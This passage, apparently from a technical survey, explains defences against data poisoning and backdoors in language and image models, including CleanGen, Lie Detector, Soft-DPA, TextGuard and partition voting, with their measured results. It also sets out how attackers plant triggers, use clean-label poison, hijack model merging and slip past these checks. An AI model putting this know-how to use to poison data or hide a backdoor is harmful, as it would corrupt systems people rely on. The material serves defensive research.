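Suppose this classifier is 80% accurate and 50 of 1,000 reviews are poisoned, each with its label switched from negative to positive. The classifier will agree with the labels of about 760 of the 950 clean reviews and about 10 poisoned reviews that it misclassifies. Only 1.3% of the reviews it agrees with are then poisoned, down from 5% of the full set. The other 230 include 40 of the 50 poisoned reviews and 190 clean ones, so most of the suspect reviews are clean, just as most alarms are false when attacks are rare.

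To recover some of these clean examples, Jin and colleagues train a second classifier on the examples whose labels match and use it to recheck the rest. They then train a third classifier to distinguish the most suspicious examples from the most reliable ones. It can learn what the poisoned texts have in common, including the trigger. They train the final model only on examples that the third classifier marks as clean.

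WeDef was tested on two datasets of film reviews and one of news articles, using BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. The triggers were individual words, whole sentences or a particular sentence structure. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 91% to 100% of the time. With the better of two methods for training the first classifier, WeDef reduced this to between 5% and 20%, and accuracy was at most 1.3 percentage points lower than for a model trained only on the clean examples. That model also gave 3% to 17% of triggered texts the attacker's label, through ordinary errors. With the simpler method, which used two typical words per category, one attack on the news articles still succeeded 89% of the time.

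In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) use the dataset's labels but train many models, each on a separate part of the data. Their method, Soft-DPA, extends a defence in which such models vote on each new input. Soft-DPA instead has the models relabel the entire training set. If 90 of 100 models call a review positive, its new label is 90% positive, and a final model learns from these softer labels. Only one of the models that relabel an example was trained on it.

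The number of parts made a large difference. The table gives Gupta and Krishna's results for attacks that switched labels:

| Task | Parts | Attack success | Accuracy | Accuracy without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83.5% | 94.4% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 100 | 13.6% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2 | 81.1% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 20 | 10.0% | 79.5% | 84.3% |
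| Spam detection | 5 | 65.6% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Spam detection | 100 | 11.8% | 96.7% | 99.4% |

Fewer than 300 poisoned examples were enough for a complete backdoor in the undefended models. If 300 of the 60,614 film reviews were poisoned, splitting the data into five parts would put about 60 poisoned reviews in each, while splitting it into 100 parts would put only about three in each. Accuracy is lower with 100 parts because each model trains on only about 600 reviews. Training 20 models on the film reviews took about 13 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for one model on all the data.

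These checks are hard to apply to generated text, because two good answers to the same question can use different words. A defender could instead measure an answer's loss under models that never trained on it, and treat a high loss as suspicious. But unusual correct answers would also have high losses.

Some recent methods for generated text use gradients instead. ProtegoFed clusters them, while *GradSentry* (2026) describes a method that scores each example separately by how evenly its gradient's strength is spread over different directions. Poisoned examples tended to have more evenly spread gradients than clean ones, so the method removes examples that score above a threshold set from the whole dataset's scores. It needs no held-out models, but it needs the training data and a separate gradient for every example.

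### Correct labels and honest exceptions

An attacker can avoid a label mismatch by poisoning only correctly labeled examples. To make a trigger produce positive predictions, the attacker adds it to reviews that really are positive. A clean model would predict "positive" for these reviews too, so the label check does not flag them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that WeDef does not work against such *clean-label* attacks.

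These attacks usually need more poison, because the model can predict "positive" from the rest of a positive review without relying on the trigger. On the film reviews, Gupta and Krishna needed almost 3,000 correctly labelled examples for a complete backdoor. They cut that number to as little as a fifth by first changing a few words in each positive review so that a model would misclassify it as negative. A model trained on the altered reviews then had to rely on the trigger to predict the correct label.

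This change could make a held-out model reject the label and flag the review. But a human checking the review would see that the label was correct and might put the review back in the training data.

A label check cannot recognise ordinary clean-label poison, but relabelling the data reduced its effect. Soft-DPA cut the success rate of these attacks from 100% to 13% on the film reviews, using 100 parts, and to 10% on the sentence pairs, using 20 parts. This may be because the softer labels are closer to what the models would predict from the rest of the text, so the final model gains less from learning the trigger.

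Conversely, models can reject correct labels on unusual examples. For instance, a sarcastic review that praises a film's "perfect running time for a nap" may be correctly labelled "negative", but models that miss the sarcasm will predict "positive". They will also predict "positive" for an enthusiastic review that an attacker has labelled "negative", so both reviews look equally suspicious.

Such exceptions may also contribute to the disagreement that set off the alarm. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, describe outliers as examples whose labels none of the good models can predict. An outlier can make models' predictions vary more for similar inputs, for instance if some models fit it and others ignore it. Outliers could have this effect whether or not they are poisoned.

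Haghighat and colleagues tested whether correcting outliers would make models agree. They used four datasets on income, reoffending, moving house and travel time, and kept the 25 best models for each. If the models' average prediction strongly contradicted a training label, the researchers reversed the label and retrained the models. This correction alone did not consistently reduce disagreement.

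Correcting outliers also did not help in combination with *local patching*, which adjusts a model's predictions where it makes similar errors on nearby examples. On the income data, patching reduced the disagreement rate by 40% on its own, but by only 27% when outliers were corrected first. The pattern was the same on the other three datasets. Finding outliers therefore does not show that they caused an alarm. Reversing their labels can also do harm by teaching a model that the sarcastic review was praise.

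Suspect examples that share a phrase and a label are more likely to be poisoned than unrelated ones. But this pattern is not conclusive, because clean texts in a rare dialect also share words.

### What to do with suspects

A defender can begin by checking the suspect examples for repeated phrases as well as wrong labels. Attackers can make this harder by varying the trigger. Gupta and Krishna used numbers in brackets, such as "(42)" and "(124)", which look natural and rarely repeat. The attack then needed about 1,000 poisoned examples, almost three times as many as with a fixed trigger.

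The order in which a person inspects examples also affects how many they must read. Gupta and Krishna ranked the film reviews by how improbable their wording was under GPT-2. A person following that ranking would have had to read about 20,000 reviews, a third of the dataset, to find 80% of the poisoned ones.

If inspection is inconclusive, the defender can remove the suspected examples, retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on them, and see whether the unusual difference disappears. Removing any data changes a model somewhat, so the defender should also retrain after removing the same number of random examples. If the difference disappears only when the suspected examples are removed, they probably contributed to it. The same test works for clients, though it cannot prove that a client acted maliciously.

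A less drastic option is to give suspects less weight, which keeps some of the useful information if they are honest. In federated averaging, suppose one of ten equally weighted clients adds a bias b to its update. The average then moves by 0.1b each round. Halving that client's weight reduces the movement to about 0.053b, so an attacker sending the same bias would need almost twice as many rounds to move the model equally far.

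## Comparing models' outputs to catch triggers and adversarial inputs

A defender who downloads a finished model, or pays another organisation to train one, may have no training data to inspect and no clients to trace. The defender can still compare the model's outputs with those of a second model. Doing this while the model is in use can also catch adversarial inputs.

### Checking each token against a second model

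When the trigger is present, a backdoored language model gives the attacker's chosen words a high probability, while a model without the backdoor usually gives them a low one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, used this difference to correct a suspect model's answers as it writes them. Their method, CleanGen, needs a reference model that divides text into the same tokens as the suspect:

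1. The suspect model proposes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model reads the same text and calculates the probability that it would have given each of these tokens.
3. For each token, CleanGen divides the suspect's probability by the reference's.
4. If the ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and any proposed after it, and inserts the reference model's own choice.
5. The suspect model continues from there.

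For example, a user asks the recipe model with the "open sesame" backdoor for a pancake recipe and includes the trigger in the request. The suspect model proposes "Penguins" as the first word with a probability of 0.9, while the reference model gives that word a probability of 0.001. The ratio is 900, so CleanGen replaces the word with the reference model's choice, perhaps "Whisk". If the suspect model then proposes "the" with a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the ratio is 3 and CleanGen keeps the word.

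CleanGen replaces a token only if the suspect model gives it at least 20 times the probability that the reference model does. Because no probability can exceed 1, CleanGen never replaces a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 5%.

Checking four tokens at a time saves computation, because the reference model can score them all in one pass. But if CleanGen rejects the first of them, the suspect has wasted its work on the other three. Suppose each token has a probability q of being rejected, and a pass through either model takes equally long. By Li and colleagues' formula, checking k tokens at a time then makes writing slower by a factor of

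(k + 1)q / [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]

With a measured q of 0.089, the predicted slowdown factor is 2.0 for one token at a time, 1.43 for four and 1.61 for ten. The actual slowdowns were a little smaller, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.53, but four tokens still gave the smallest slowdown.

Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoors in models with seven billion parameters. The backdoors made the models express a chosen sentiment, add a line to computer code, favour a brand or give harmful answers. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 20% and 77% of the time. CleanGen reduced this to at most 3%, and the models' scores on a test of general helpfulness hardly changed. The choice of threshold made little difference, as no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time at any value from 5 to 50.

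The reference model doesn't have to be completely clean. When Li and colleagues used references with a different backdoor from the suspect's, attack success stayed at 5% or less. They did not test a reference with the same backdoor, and they list this case as a limitation.

CleanGen repairs answers, but a defender might also want to use it to detect triggered requests. The share of tokens it replaces is an unreliable signal for this. That share was below 5% for ordinary requests and usually higher for triggered ones, but it was lower than in ordinary answers for the code attack, because that attack added only a short command, print("pwned!"), to a long piece of otherwise normal code. The largest single ratio in an answer might be a better signal, but a defender would first have to measure how large it gets in clean answers.

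### When the attacker's answer is plausible

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, tested CleanGen against triggers that are hard to find in the text. Their attack uses an emotional style as the trigger. They took 364 ordinary instructions, about 1% of the training data, and had a language model rewrite them in an emotional tone, for example as angry demands. They paired each rewritten instruction with a fixed response. The backdoored Llama 2 model gave this response to 99.55% of emotional requests. A filter that removes unusual words reduced this only to 99.45%, because no particular word is the trigger.

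CleanGen reduced the attack's success rate to zero. It did the same for two other attacks, which had succeeded 90% and 99% of the time. The first required two trigger words together, and the second was triggered by a sentence structure. The form of the trigger makes little difference to CleanGen because it examines the answer instead of the request. However, the test conditions favoured CleanGen. The reference was a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and the attacker's answer was a fixed text that such a model would be very unlikely to write.

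*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which CleanGen mostly fails. The paper studies model merging, in which a user combines the parameters of several models into one that can do all their tasks. An attacker who publishes one of these models can pass a backdoor to the merged model. Yuan and colleagues built a merged model with a backdoor from Llama-3-8B. It could judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, whether a passage answered a question and whether a message was hateful. In one version, the trigger made the model answer "merging", and in another, give the wrong label. Their reference model had learned a fourth task, sorting news articles by topic.

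| Attacker's target | Reference model's training | Attack success without CleanGen | Attack success with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, code, brand or harmful answer | General instructions | 20–77% | 0–3% |
| Fixed response | Same task | 90–99.6% | 0% |
| The word "merging" | Different task | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong label | Different task | 96% | 70–72% |

Yuan and colleagues do not explain why the wrong labels survived, but the ratio may explain it. Suppose a hateful message contains the trigger. The suspect model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.98, and the reference model gives it 0.3. The ratio is about 3.3, far below 20, so the wrong label stays. But the word "merging" makes no sense as an answer to any of the three tasks, and if the reference model gives it a probability of 0.0001, the ratio is nearly 10,000.

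A reference trained on the same task would help with easy cases. If it gave "harmless" a probability of 0.02, the ratio would be 49 and CleanGen would replace the label. On a harder message, even a good reference might give the wrong label a probability of 0.1, which is high enough that CleanGen would keep the label. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested wrong labels with such a reference, so their results don't show how much of the remaining 70% it would remove.

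The mismatched reference also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. With CleanGen, accuracy on hateful messages without the trigger fell from 85% to 57% in the version with the fixed word, and from 84% to 61% in the version with wrong labels. A reference that has never learned a task may give the correct label a very low probability, and CleanGen then replaces the correct answer with a worse one.

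Lowering CleanGen's threshold for labels would catch more wrong labels, but it would also leave most decisions to the reference model. With two labels, a threshold of 2 and a suspect model that is nearly certain of its answer, CleanGen would override the suspect almost every time the reference gave the other label a higher probability. A defender whose reference model is good enough to make those decisions could use it instead of the suspect model.

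An attacker might also evade CleanGen in longer texts, because CleanGen checks each token separately. Suppose the attacker's sentence has ten tokens, the suspect model is nearly certain of each, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.2. Every ratio is then about 5, which is too low for CleanGen to replace any of them, but the probability that the reference model would write the whole sentence is only about one in ten million. A defender could detect this by multiplying the ratios over several tokens, although the products would also vary more in clean text. Li and colleagues' sentiment attack is somewhat similar, because a biased answer can consist of ordinary words, but CleanGen still reduced its success rate from 35% to 2%.

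All the suspect models in these tests had seven or eight billion parameters. With smaller models, a ratio of 20 might be more common in clean text, because clean copies of small models are less likely to agree on the next word. The defender would have to check how often CleanGen replaces ordinary words before relying on the usual threshold.

### Searching for the trigger

CleanGen can act only when somebody uses the trigger. A defender who wants to find a backdoor before releasing a model has to search for inputs that activate it. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, do this by comparing models from two providers. As in RTTD, a customer pays independent organisations to do the same training job, but Lie Detector also tries to reconstruct the trigger:

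1. The customer gives both providers the same data and training instructions, and receives a model from each.
2. Using about 1,000 clean images, the customer searches for a small pattern that makes the two models' internal representations as different as possible when it appears in an image. The search also favours patterns that push a model towards one particular output.
3. The customer fine-tunes both models on 10% of the clean data and tests the pattern again.
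4. If the pattern's success rate on a model falls by more than 20 percentage points, the customer treats that model as backdoored.

The search uses two adjustable images. A *mask*, m, determines which pixels change, and a *pattern*, p, determines what they change to. An original image x becomes

m × p + (1 − m) × x

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original image, and where it is 0, the image stays the same.

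Wang and colleagues compare representations using *centred kernel alignment*. For each model, they calculate how similar its internal representations of every pair of images are, and then measure how well the two models' sets of similarities match. A perfect match scores 1. Rotating or enlarging either model's representation does not change the score, so the two models can have different architectures. In the last of four layers of an image classifier, the alignment was 0.87 for clean models and 0.43 for backdoored ones. In the first layer, it was 0.97 and 0.95, so comparing early layers would barely have distinguished clean models from backdoored ones.

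The fine-tuning step is necessary because a search can also find patterns that make a clean model give wrong outputs, even though nobody planted them. Wang and colleagues assume that further training on clean data weakens a planted backdoor much more than it weakens these accidental flaws. In one set of tests, Lie Detector wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models without this step and none with it.

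For image classifiers, Wang and colleagues tested Lie Detector on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models per attack. Its detection rate was 97.5% to 100%, with false alarms on at most 5% of clean models. For LLaVA, which answers questions about images, the detection rate was 90% to 95%, with false alarms on up to 10%. The lowest detection rate in any test was 80%, for another model that combines images and text. The final version of *Lie Detector* reports improving on the best earlier methods by 4.4% for supervised image classifiers, 1.7% for self-supervised models and 10.6% for models that generate text from images.

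These results do not show that the method works for text alone, because the search changed only the image, even in the models that generate text. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, which lets the search improve a pattern gradually, whereas a word can only be replaced with another word. Some text triggers, such as an angry tone, also have no fixed pattern to find.

Liu and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the fine-tuning step. They fine-tuned backdoored language models on clean data for four passes and measured how often the triggers still worked. On Llama 2, the success rate of the emotional trigger fell only from 99.55% to 94.1%. Of the six attacks that had worked before fine-tuning, four lost less than 20 points on Llama 2 and four on Vicuna. By Lie Detector's rule, a defender who had found those triggers would have classified the models as clean. This suggests that a threshold chosen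 for image models may not suit language models, though it doesn't test Lie Detector directly, because Lie Detector would measure the pattern it had reconstructed instead of the original trigger.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know how the customer will check the models. An attacker who did know could train the backdoored model so that its representations stay close to a clean model's, or so that the backdoor resists fine-tuning.

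### Comparing a suspect with a pool of models

Comparing two models can reveal a difference, but not whether that difference is unusual. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) address this in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* by training a pool of models for comparison. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and pays a company to train an image classifier, to find out whether the company adds a *semantic backdoor*. This kind of backdoor responds to a natural category of images instead of an artificial pattern. For example, a backdoored classifier might label fruit and vegetables as horses. The authority knows the training data and instructions, so it can train its own models in the same way.

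The authority trains 14 clean models with different random seeds and 14 models with backdoors of its own. It then scores the company's model in three steps:

1. It runs the company's model and each clean model on the same images and measures how much their outputs differ.
2. It takes the median of the distances to the clean models as the suspect's score.
3. It compares the score with a threshold that separates the clean and poisoned models in its pool as well as possible.

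The clean models show how much the results of training normally vary, as the calibration runs do for Multi-Model Rotation. Comparing the poisoned models with them shows how much more a backdoor tends to change a model, although the company's backdoor may be quite different.

Berta and colleagues measured performance with Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models accepted, minus 1. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and perfect classification scores 1. On two collections of photographs, the method scored 0.86 with ordinary training and 1.00 with *adversarial training*, in which the models also learn from images altered to fool them. Five existing backdoor detectors scored between −0.07 and 0.64 on the same models. Because there were only 28 models to classify, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 0.80.

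Unlike Wang and colleagues, Berta and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method. This attacker trains a clean model, then trains a copy of it to learn the backdoor while keeping the copy's outputs on clean images close to the original's. The two models are then hard to tell apart on ordinary test images.

The authority can generate more revealing images from the suspect model itself by searching for ones that the model confidently assigns to a category but represents differently from that category's normal examples. For a model that had learned to label fruit and vegetables as horses, the generated "horses" looked rather like fruit.

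In the most varied test, half of the 50 models were clean and half had backdoors, some of them hidden in this way. With the generated images, Youden's J was 0.72 (86% correct decisions) with 180 models in the authority's pool and 0.68 with 28. With ordinary test images, J was only 0.48 and 0.39, respectively. Choosing better images therefore helped much more than enlarging the pool, for the same reason that a random probe set can miss a backdoor in a language model.

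These experiments did not test the method on text, and it would be expensive for a language model trained from scratch. Berta and colleagues estimate that it costs about 100 times as much as training one model. It would be more practical for small adapters, provided the defender knew the training data and settings. The comparison would be impossible if a company trained on private data. The method can also flag a company that merely trained for less time than agreed to save money, because its model would also differ from the authority's.

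### Adversarial inputs

Searching for a backdoor does not protect a model against adversarial inputs, but running several models on the same input might reveal that it is adversarial. An attacker usually designs such an input to fool a particular model. If another model still labels it correctly, the disagreement between them is a warning.

In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how often adversarial inputs made for one model fail to fool others. They used small decision trees with nearly equal accuracy. For each dataset, they generated altered examples that fooled the best tree and tested the other trees on them. Trees that made predictions similar to the best tree's usually failed too, while some of those that differed most remained accurate.

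Hsu and colleagues were interested in *reactive robustness*, which means switching to another good model after someone discovers an attack. They did not test disagreement as an alarm, but a simple inequality connects the two uses. For any two models A and B and any set of inputs,

|error rate of A − error rate of B| ≤ share of inputs on which A and B disagree

This holds because the models' answers must differ wherever one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose an attack makes A wrong on 90% of the altered inputs but B wrong on only 30%. The models must then disagree on at least 60% of those inputs, and a defender who compared their answers would flag them. If A is wrong on 90% but the models disagree on only 5%, B must be wrong on at least 85%, and switching to B would hardly help.

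For linear models, Hsu and colleagues calculate how much of an attack carries over. A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results. Its *margin* on an example is how far the total lies on the correct side of the boundary between two labels. If the attacker moves every input by a distance η in the direction that hurts model A most, model B's margin falls by

η × ‖w_B‖ × cos(angle between w_A and w_B)

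where w_A and w_B are the lists of weights. Let B's weights have length 1 and η be 0.5. If the two lists point in the same direction, B's margin falls by 0.5. At an angle of 60 degrees it falls by 0.25, and at 90 degrees it does not fall at all. Two models whose boundaries are parallel therefore share the weakness fully, even if they sometimes give different labels because one boundary is shifted. The general amount of disagreement between two models does not show whether they will disagree about a particular attack.

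Models also disagree for reasons unrelated to attacks, so most alarms might be false. Three of the language models that Gomez and colleagues trained to recognise toxic text would disagree on about 12% of the test texts. If 10 of 1,000 such texts were adversarial and the models disagreed on 60% of those 10, the defender would get 6 real alarms and about 119 false ones. Ordinary text would probably cause fewer false alarms, but the defender would still need another check before rejecting an input.

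Keeping several different models can also expose private training data if outsiders obtain the models. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on 100 examples and gave up to 200 trees to an attack that reconstructs training data. The reconstruction became more accurate with more trees, and was most accurate when they chose trees that differed strongly from each other.

Averaging helps explain this. Each model's predictions contain errors of its own, which partly cancel when someone averages several models. If a Rashomon set contains N models, the average of m randomly chosen ones has a variance of

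σ² × (N − m) / [(N − 1)m]

around the average of the whole set, where σ² is the variance among single models. In a set of 1,000 models, ten models reduce the variance by about 90% and 100 models by about 99%. The average can therefore tell an outsider more about the overall pattern in the training data than any one model can. It doesn't necessarily reveal whether a particular person's record was in the data, which is a separate question.

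A defender can limit this leakage by keeping the comparison models private and releasing only one. Multi-Model Rotation makes that harder because clients must receive the replicas to train them. A malicious client that takes part in several rounds could collect different replicas and design an adversarial input that works against all of them.

### Transfer and shared errors

An attacker does not always need access to every model. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial inputs often *transfer*, meaning that those designed for one model also fool others. Among their own trees, attacks transferred mainly to trees that made predictions similar to those of the attacked tree.

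A defender who wants one set of models to detect both poison and adversarial inputs faces a conflict. Replicas with the same starting parameters help detect poison because they differ little when the data are clean, but this similarity also makes an input designed for one replica more likely to fool them all. For adversarial inputs, models with different starting parameters, architectures or training data are probably a better choice, although they would also disagree more on ordinary text. The experiments on trees and linear models cannot show how large either effect would be for small language models.

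Language models also make many of the same mistakes without an attacker. Gomez and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. With two possible labels, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If both have an error rate of e and they disagree on a share d of texts, the share that both get wrong is

e − d/2

The reference model for the ToxiGen group was wrong on 17% of the texts in its best collection and on more in the other three. Pairs of models in the group disagreed on 8.3% of texts. If the models were about as accurate as the reference, both models in a pair were wrong on at least 17% minus half of 8.3%, or about 13%, of texts. They would then have given the same wrong label for at least three quarters of the texts that each model got wrong. If errors had been independent, two models that were each wrong on 17% of texts would have disagreed on about 28%.

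These models differed only in their random seeds, so they probably shared more errors than unrelated models would. Tests with 100 copies of BERT showed that adding copies helps only up to a point.

An attacker can exploit shared errors by looking for texts that similar models already misclassify. Suppose a defender runs three toxicity classifiers, and all of them label an insulting abbreviation as harmless. A message that uses it will get three matching labels, so comparing them won't flag it. The attacker could find such an abbreviation without access to the defender's models, using only a similar public one.

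### When both models have the backdoor

All these comparisons measure differences, so behaviour that the models share cancels out. If the recipe model and CleanGen's reference both have the "open sesame" backdoor, the recipe model might give "Penguins" a probability of 0.9 and the reference 0.85. The ratio would be 1.06, so CleanGen would keep the word. With Lie Detector, two providers who planted the same backdoor would return models that respond similarly to the trigger, so the search for differing representations would find little. The part of the search that looks for a strong effect on the output might still reveal the trigger. The authority in Berta and colleagues' scenario would have the same problem if its supposedly clean training data contained the poison, because the company's model would then resemble the models in the clean pool.

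Two models whose developers have no contact can still have the same backdoor, for instance because they were trained on the same poisoned documents or started from the same poisoned base model. Adding reference models helps only if some of them lack the backdoor, and even then detection depends on how the defender combines their outputs. Suppose three of five reference models share the suspect's backdoor, and the two clean ones disagree with its triggered answer. The defender will catch the attack if one disagreement is enough to flag an answer, but not if a majority must disagree.

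The more sensitive rule also produces more false alarms, because each reference model makes its own errors. If each of the five wrongly flags 2% of clean answers, independently of the others, at least one will flag 9.6% of them. A majority rule would wrongly flag fewer than one clean answer in 10,000.

CleanGen requires the suspect and reference models to use the same tokens, so the easiest reference to find is often a relative of the suspect. This makes a shared backdoor more likely. Li and colleagues built their references from Llama models to check other models based on Llama. If someone had poisoned the common base model, both could have inherited the backdoor. A reference from an unrelated family would reduce this risk, but its tokens might not match the suspect's, in which case the defender would have to compare the probabilities of whole words or sentences.

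## Limiting the harm by voting and consensus

A defender who cannot find the poisoned data that triggered an alarm may still need a usable system. One option is to keep several models and combine their answers by voting or consensus, so that a poisoned minority cannot control the result. The defender doesn't have to know which models are poisoned, and can sometimes calculate how much poisoned data it would take to change a particular answer.

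### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method on which most later work builds:

1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each training example to a shard, using only the content of that example.
2. The defender trains one classifier on each shard.
3. The classifiers vote on every new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

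Assigning examples to shards by hash prevents an inserted example from moving the others. If the defender instead assigned them in rotation, one extra example at the front would push all the later ones into different shards and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so the defender fixes the random seeds and the order of the examples.

Adding or removing one training example then changes one shard, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. After k changes, the gap is at most 2k votes smaller, so the leader is certain to win if

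votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 20 models vote 15 to 5 that a review is negative. The answer survives any four changes, because that requires a margin of 9 and the margin here is 10. At worst, four changes would make the vote 11 to 9. A fifth change could produce a 10 to 10 tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of whichever label comes first in a fixed list, so the answer would survive the fifth change only if "negative" came before "positive".

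A change here means one insertion or one removal. Editing an example counts as two, because the hash function may put the edited version in a different shard. The 15-to-5 vote is therefore safe against four inserted examples but only two edited ones.

The defender does not need clean data to use this guarantee. If the attacker made at most four changes to the data, undoing them would alter at most four votes, so models trained on the original data would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not work on models trained without poison.

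A wide margin limits how much a small amount of poison can have influenced an answer, but the answer may still be wrong because clean models can share a mistake. A narrow margin can occur without any poisoning. When Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10 into 50 shards, the individual models were right only 56% of the time even without poison, so close votes were likely.

| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half the test images survive |
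|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

The last column counts only images that the vote also classified correctly. With 1,000 shards, the vote was wrong on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images, so the column has no figure for that case.

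Even when the vote is unanimous, the answer is guaranteed to withstand only about half as many changes as there are shards. To cover the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a defender would need 501 shards and a unanimous vote. Adding shards also leaves less data for each model. On the digits, going from 1,200 to 3,000 shards strengthened the typical guarantee and slightly lowered accuracy, but on CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 weakened the guarantee and lowered accuracy.

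The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images, without labels, and use its shard only to learn the labels. With 1,000 shards, this version's vote was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10, and it stayed correct on at least half the test images with 392 training labels changed. A language model pre-trained on trusted text might have a similar advantage, because each shard would only have to teach it the task.

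### Splitting by words or by clients

Deep Partition Aggregation offers no guarantee against an attacker who can insert thousands of examples, even if they all contain the same one-word trigger. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by splitting the texts instead of the dataset. A hash function assigns every word to one of several groups, which divides each training text into fragments. Each fragment keeps the label of the whole text, and the defender trains one classifier per group. The system splits new texts in the same way, and the classifiers vote.

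Since a given word always goes to the same group, a one-word trigger can affect only one classifier, however many poisoned examples contain it. A two-word trigger such as "open sesame" can affect at most two. The margin rule is the same as before, with trigger words in place of changed examples. If seven classifiers vote 6 to 1, the margin of 5 is large enough that no two-word trigger can change the result. TextGuard also sorts the words in each fragment into a fixed order, so the word order of an unusual sentence structure cannot serve as a trigger.

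The guarantee covers the trigger but not wrong labels. If an attacker adds a trigger to negative reviews and relabels them as positive, the wrong labels reach every group. Pei and colleagues therefore compare the result with that of classifiers trained on the same number of wrong labels but no trigger words.

With BERT, TextGuard reduced the success rate of one clean-label attack on film reviews to 17.5%, while every existing defence tested left it above 90%. But the reviews averaged 19 words, so splitting them into seven groups leaves fewer than three words per fragment on average, and "not" may end up in a different group from "bad". A variant that keeps the whole test text and the original word order is more accurate but loses the guarantee. An emotional style like the one in Liu and colleagues' attack could involve too many words for the guarantee to apply.

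In federated learning, one malicious client can poison as many of its own examples as it likes, so a useful guarantee must be stated in terms of the number of malicious clients. Cao and colleagues derived such a guarantee for a system in which many models vote, each trained on a fixed random group of clients. Let u be the share of models whose group includes at least one malicious client. In the worst case, all of these models switch their votes from the leading label to the runner-up. The leading label still wins if its original lead, as a share of all votes, is greater than 2u.

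With 20 malicious clients among 1,000 and groups of ten, u is about 18%, so the lead has to exceed 37 percentage points. A vote of 70% to 30% would be safe, but 65% to 35% would not. In a test on handwritten digits, a vote among 500 models classified 88% of images correctly and with a large enough lead. No image had a guarantee once 61 clients were malicious. A single shared model had no guarantee against even one malicious client, though it was more accurate when all the clients were honest.

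Multi-Model Rotation could not offer this guarantee, because its changing groups bring u close to 100% within a few rounds.

### Why generated text is harder

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains why the guarantee for classifiers does not carry over directly to language models. A classifier chooses once from a short list of labels, while a language model chooses repeatedly from tens of thousands of tokens.

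Each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose 20 models have written "Whisk the" and vote 18 to 2 for "eggs" as the next word. That margin gives little protection if an attacker can change "Whisk" to "Boil", because the models would then be voting on how to continue a different sentence. The guarantee for one token therefore holds only if the guarantees for all earlier tokens hold too.

Generated text also has many acceptable versions. If half the models begin with "Whisk" and half with "Beat", the margin is zero, although either word would do. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two kinds of guarantee:

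- *Stability* means that an attacker who makes at most k changes to the training data cannot alter any token of the answer.
- *Validity* means that such an attacker cannot make the models produce a particular harmful output.

In one of their examples, a user asks for cleaning advice. Changing the first word of the answer from "You" to "To" breaks stability but does no harm, whereas advice to mix bleach with ammonia breaks validity.

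To guarantee stability, the models vote on one token, add the winner to the text and vote on the next. The guarantee for a passage is the weakest guarantee among its tokens. To check validity, the defender chooses a harmful phrase, gives the models the prompt and the beginning of that phrase, and calculates how many votes an attacker would have to change to make the phrase's next token win. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest number along the phrase. This is cautious because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win every vote, including the hardest one.

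Their method for counting these votes is called Targeted Partition Aggregation. Suppose 12 of 20 models vote for "Whisk", 6 for "Beat" and 2 for "Penguins", the attacker's word. The attacker does best by always taking votes from whichever rival is ahead:

| Votes moved to "Penguins" | Whisk | Beat | Penguins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

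Moving five votes to "Penguins" produces a tie, and moving six makes it win outright. Moving only three votes from "Whisk" to "Beat" would produce a tie at 9 to 9, so the answer is stable against only two changes. If "Whisk" and "Beat" had started with 9 votes each, the answer would have had no stability, but "Penguins" would still have needed six more votes to win.

The general method lowers the leading token to the level of the second, then both to the level of the third, and so on until the target wins. The formula in the paper does not reproduce the count in this example. If the researchers' code has the same error, some of their validity figures could be wrong.

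### Tests on small language models

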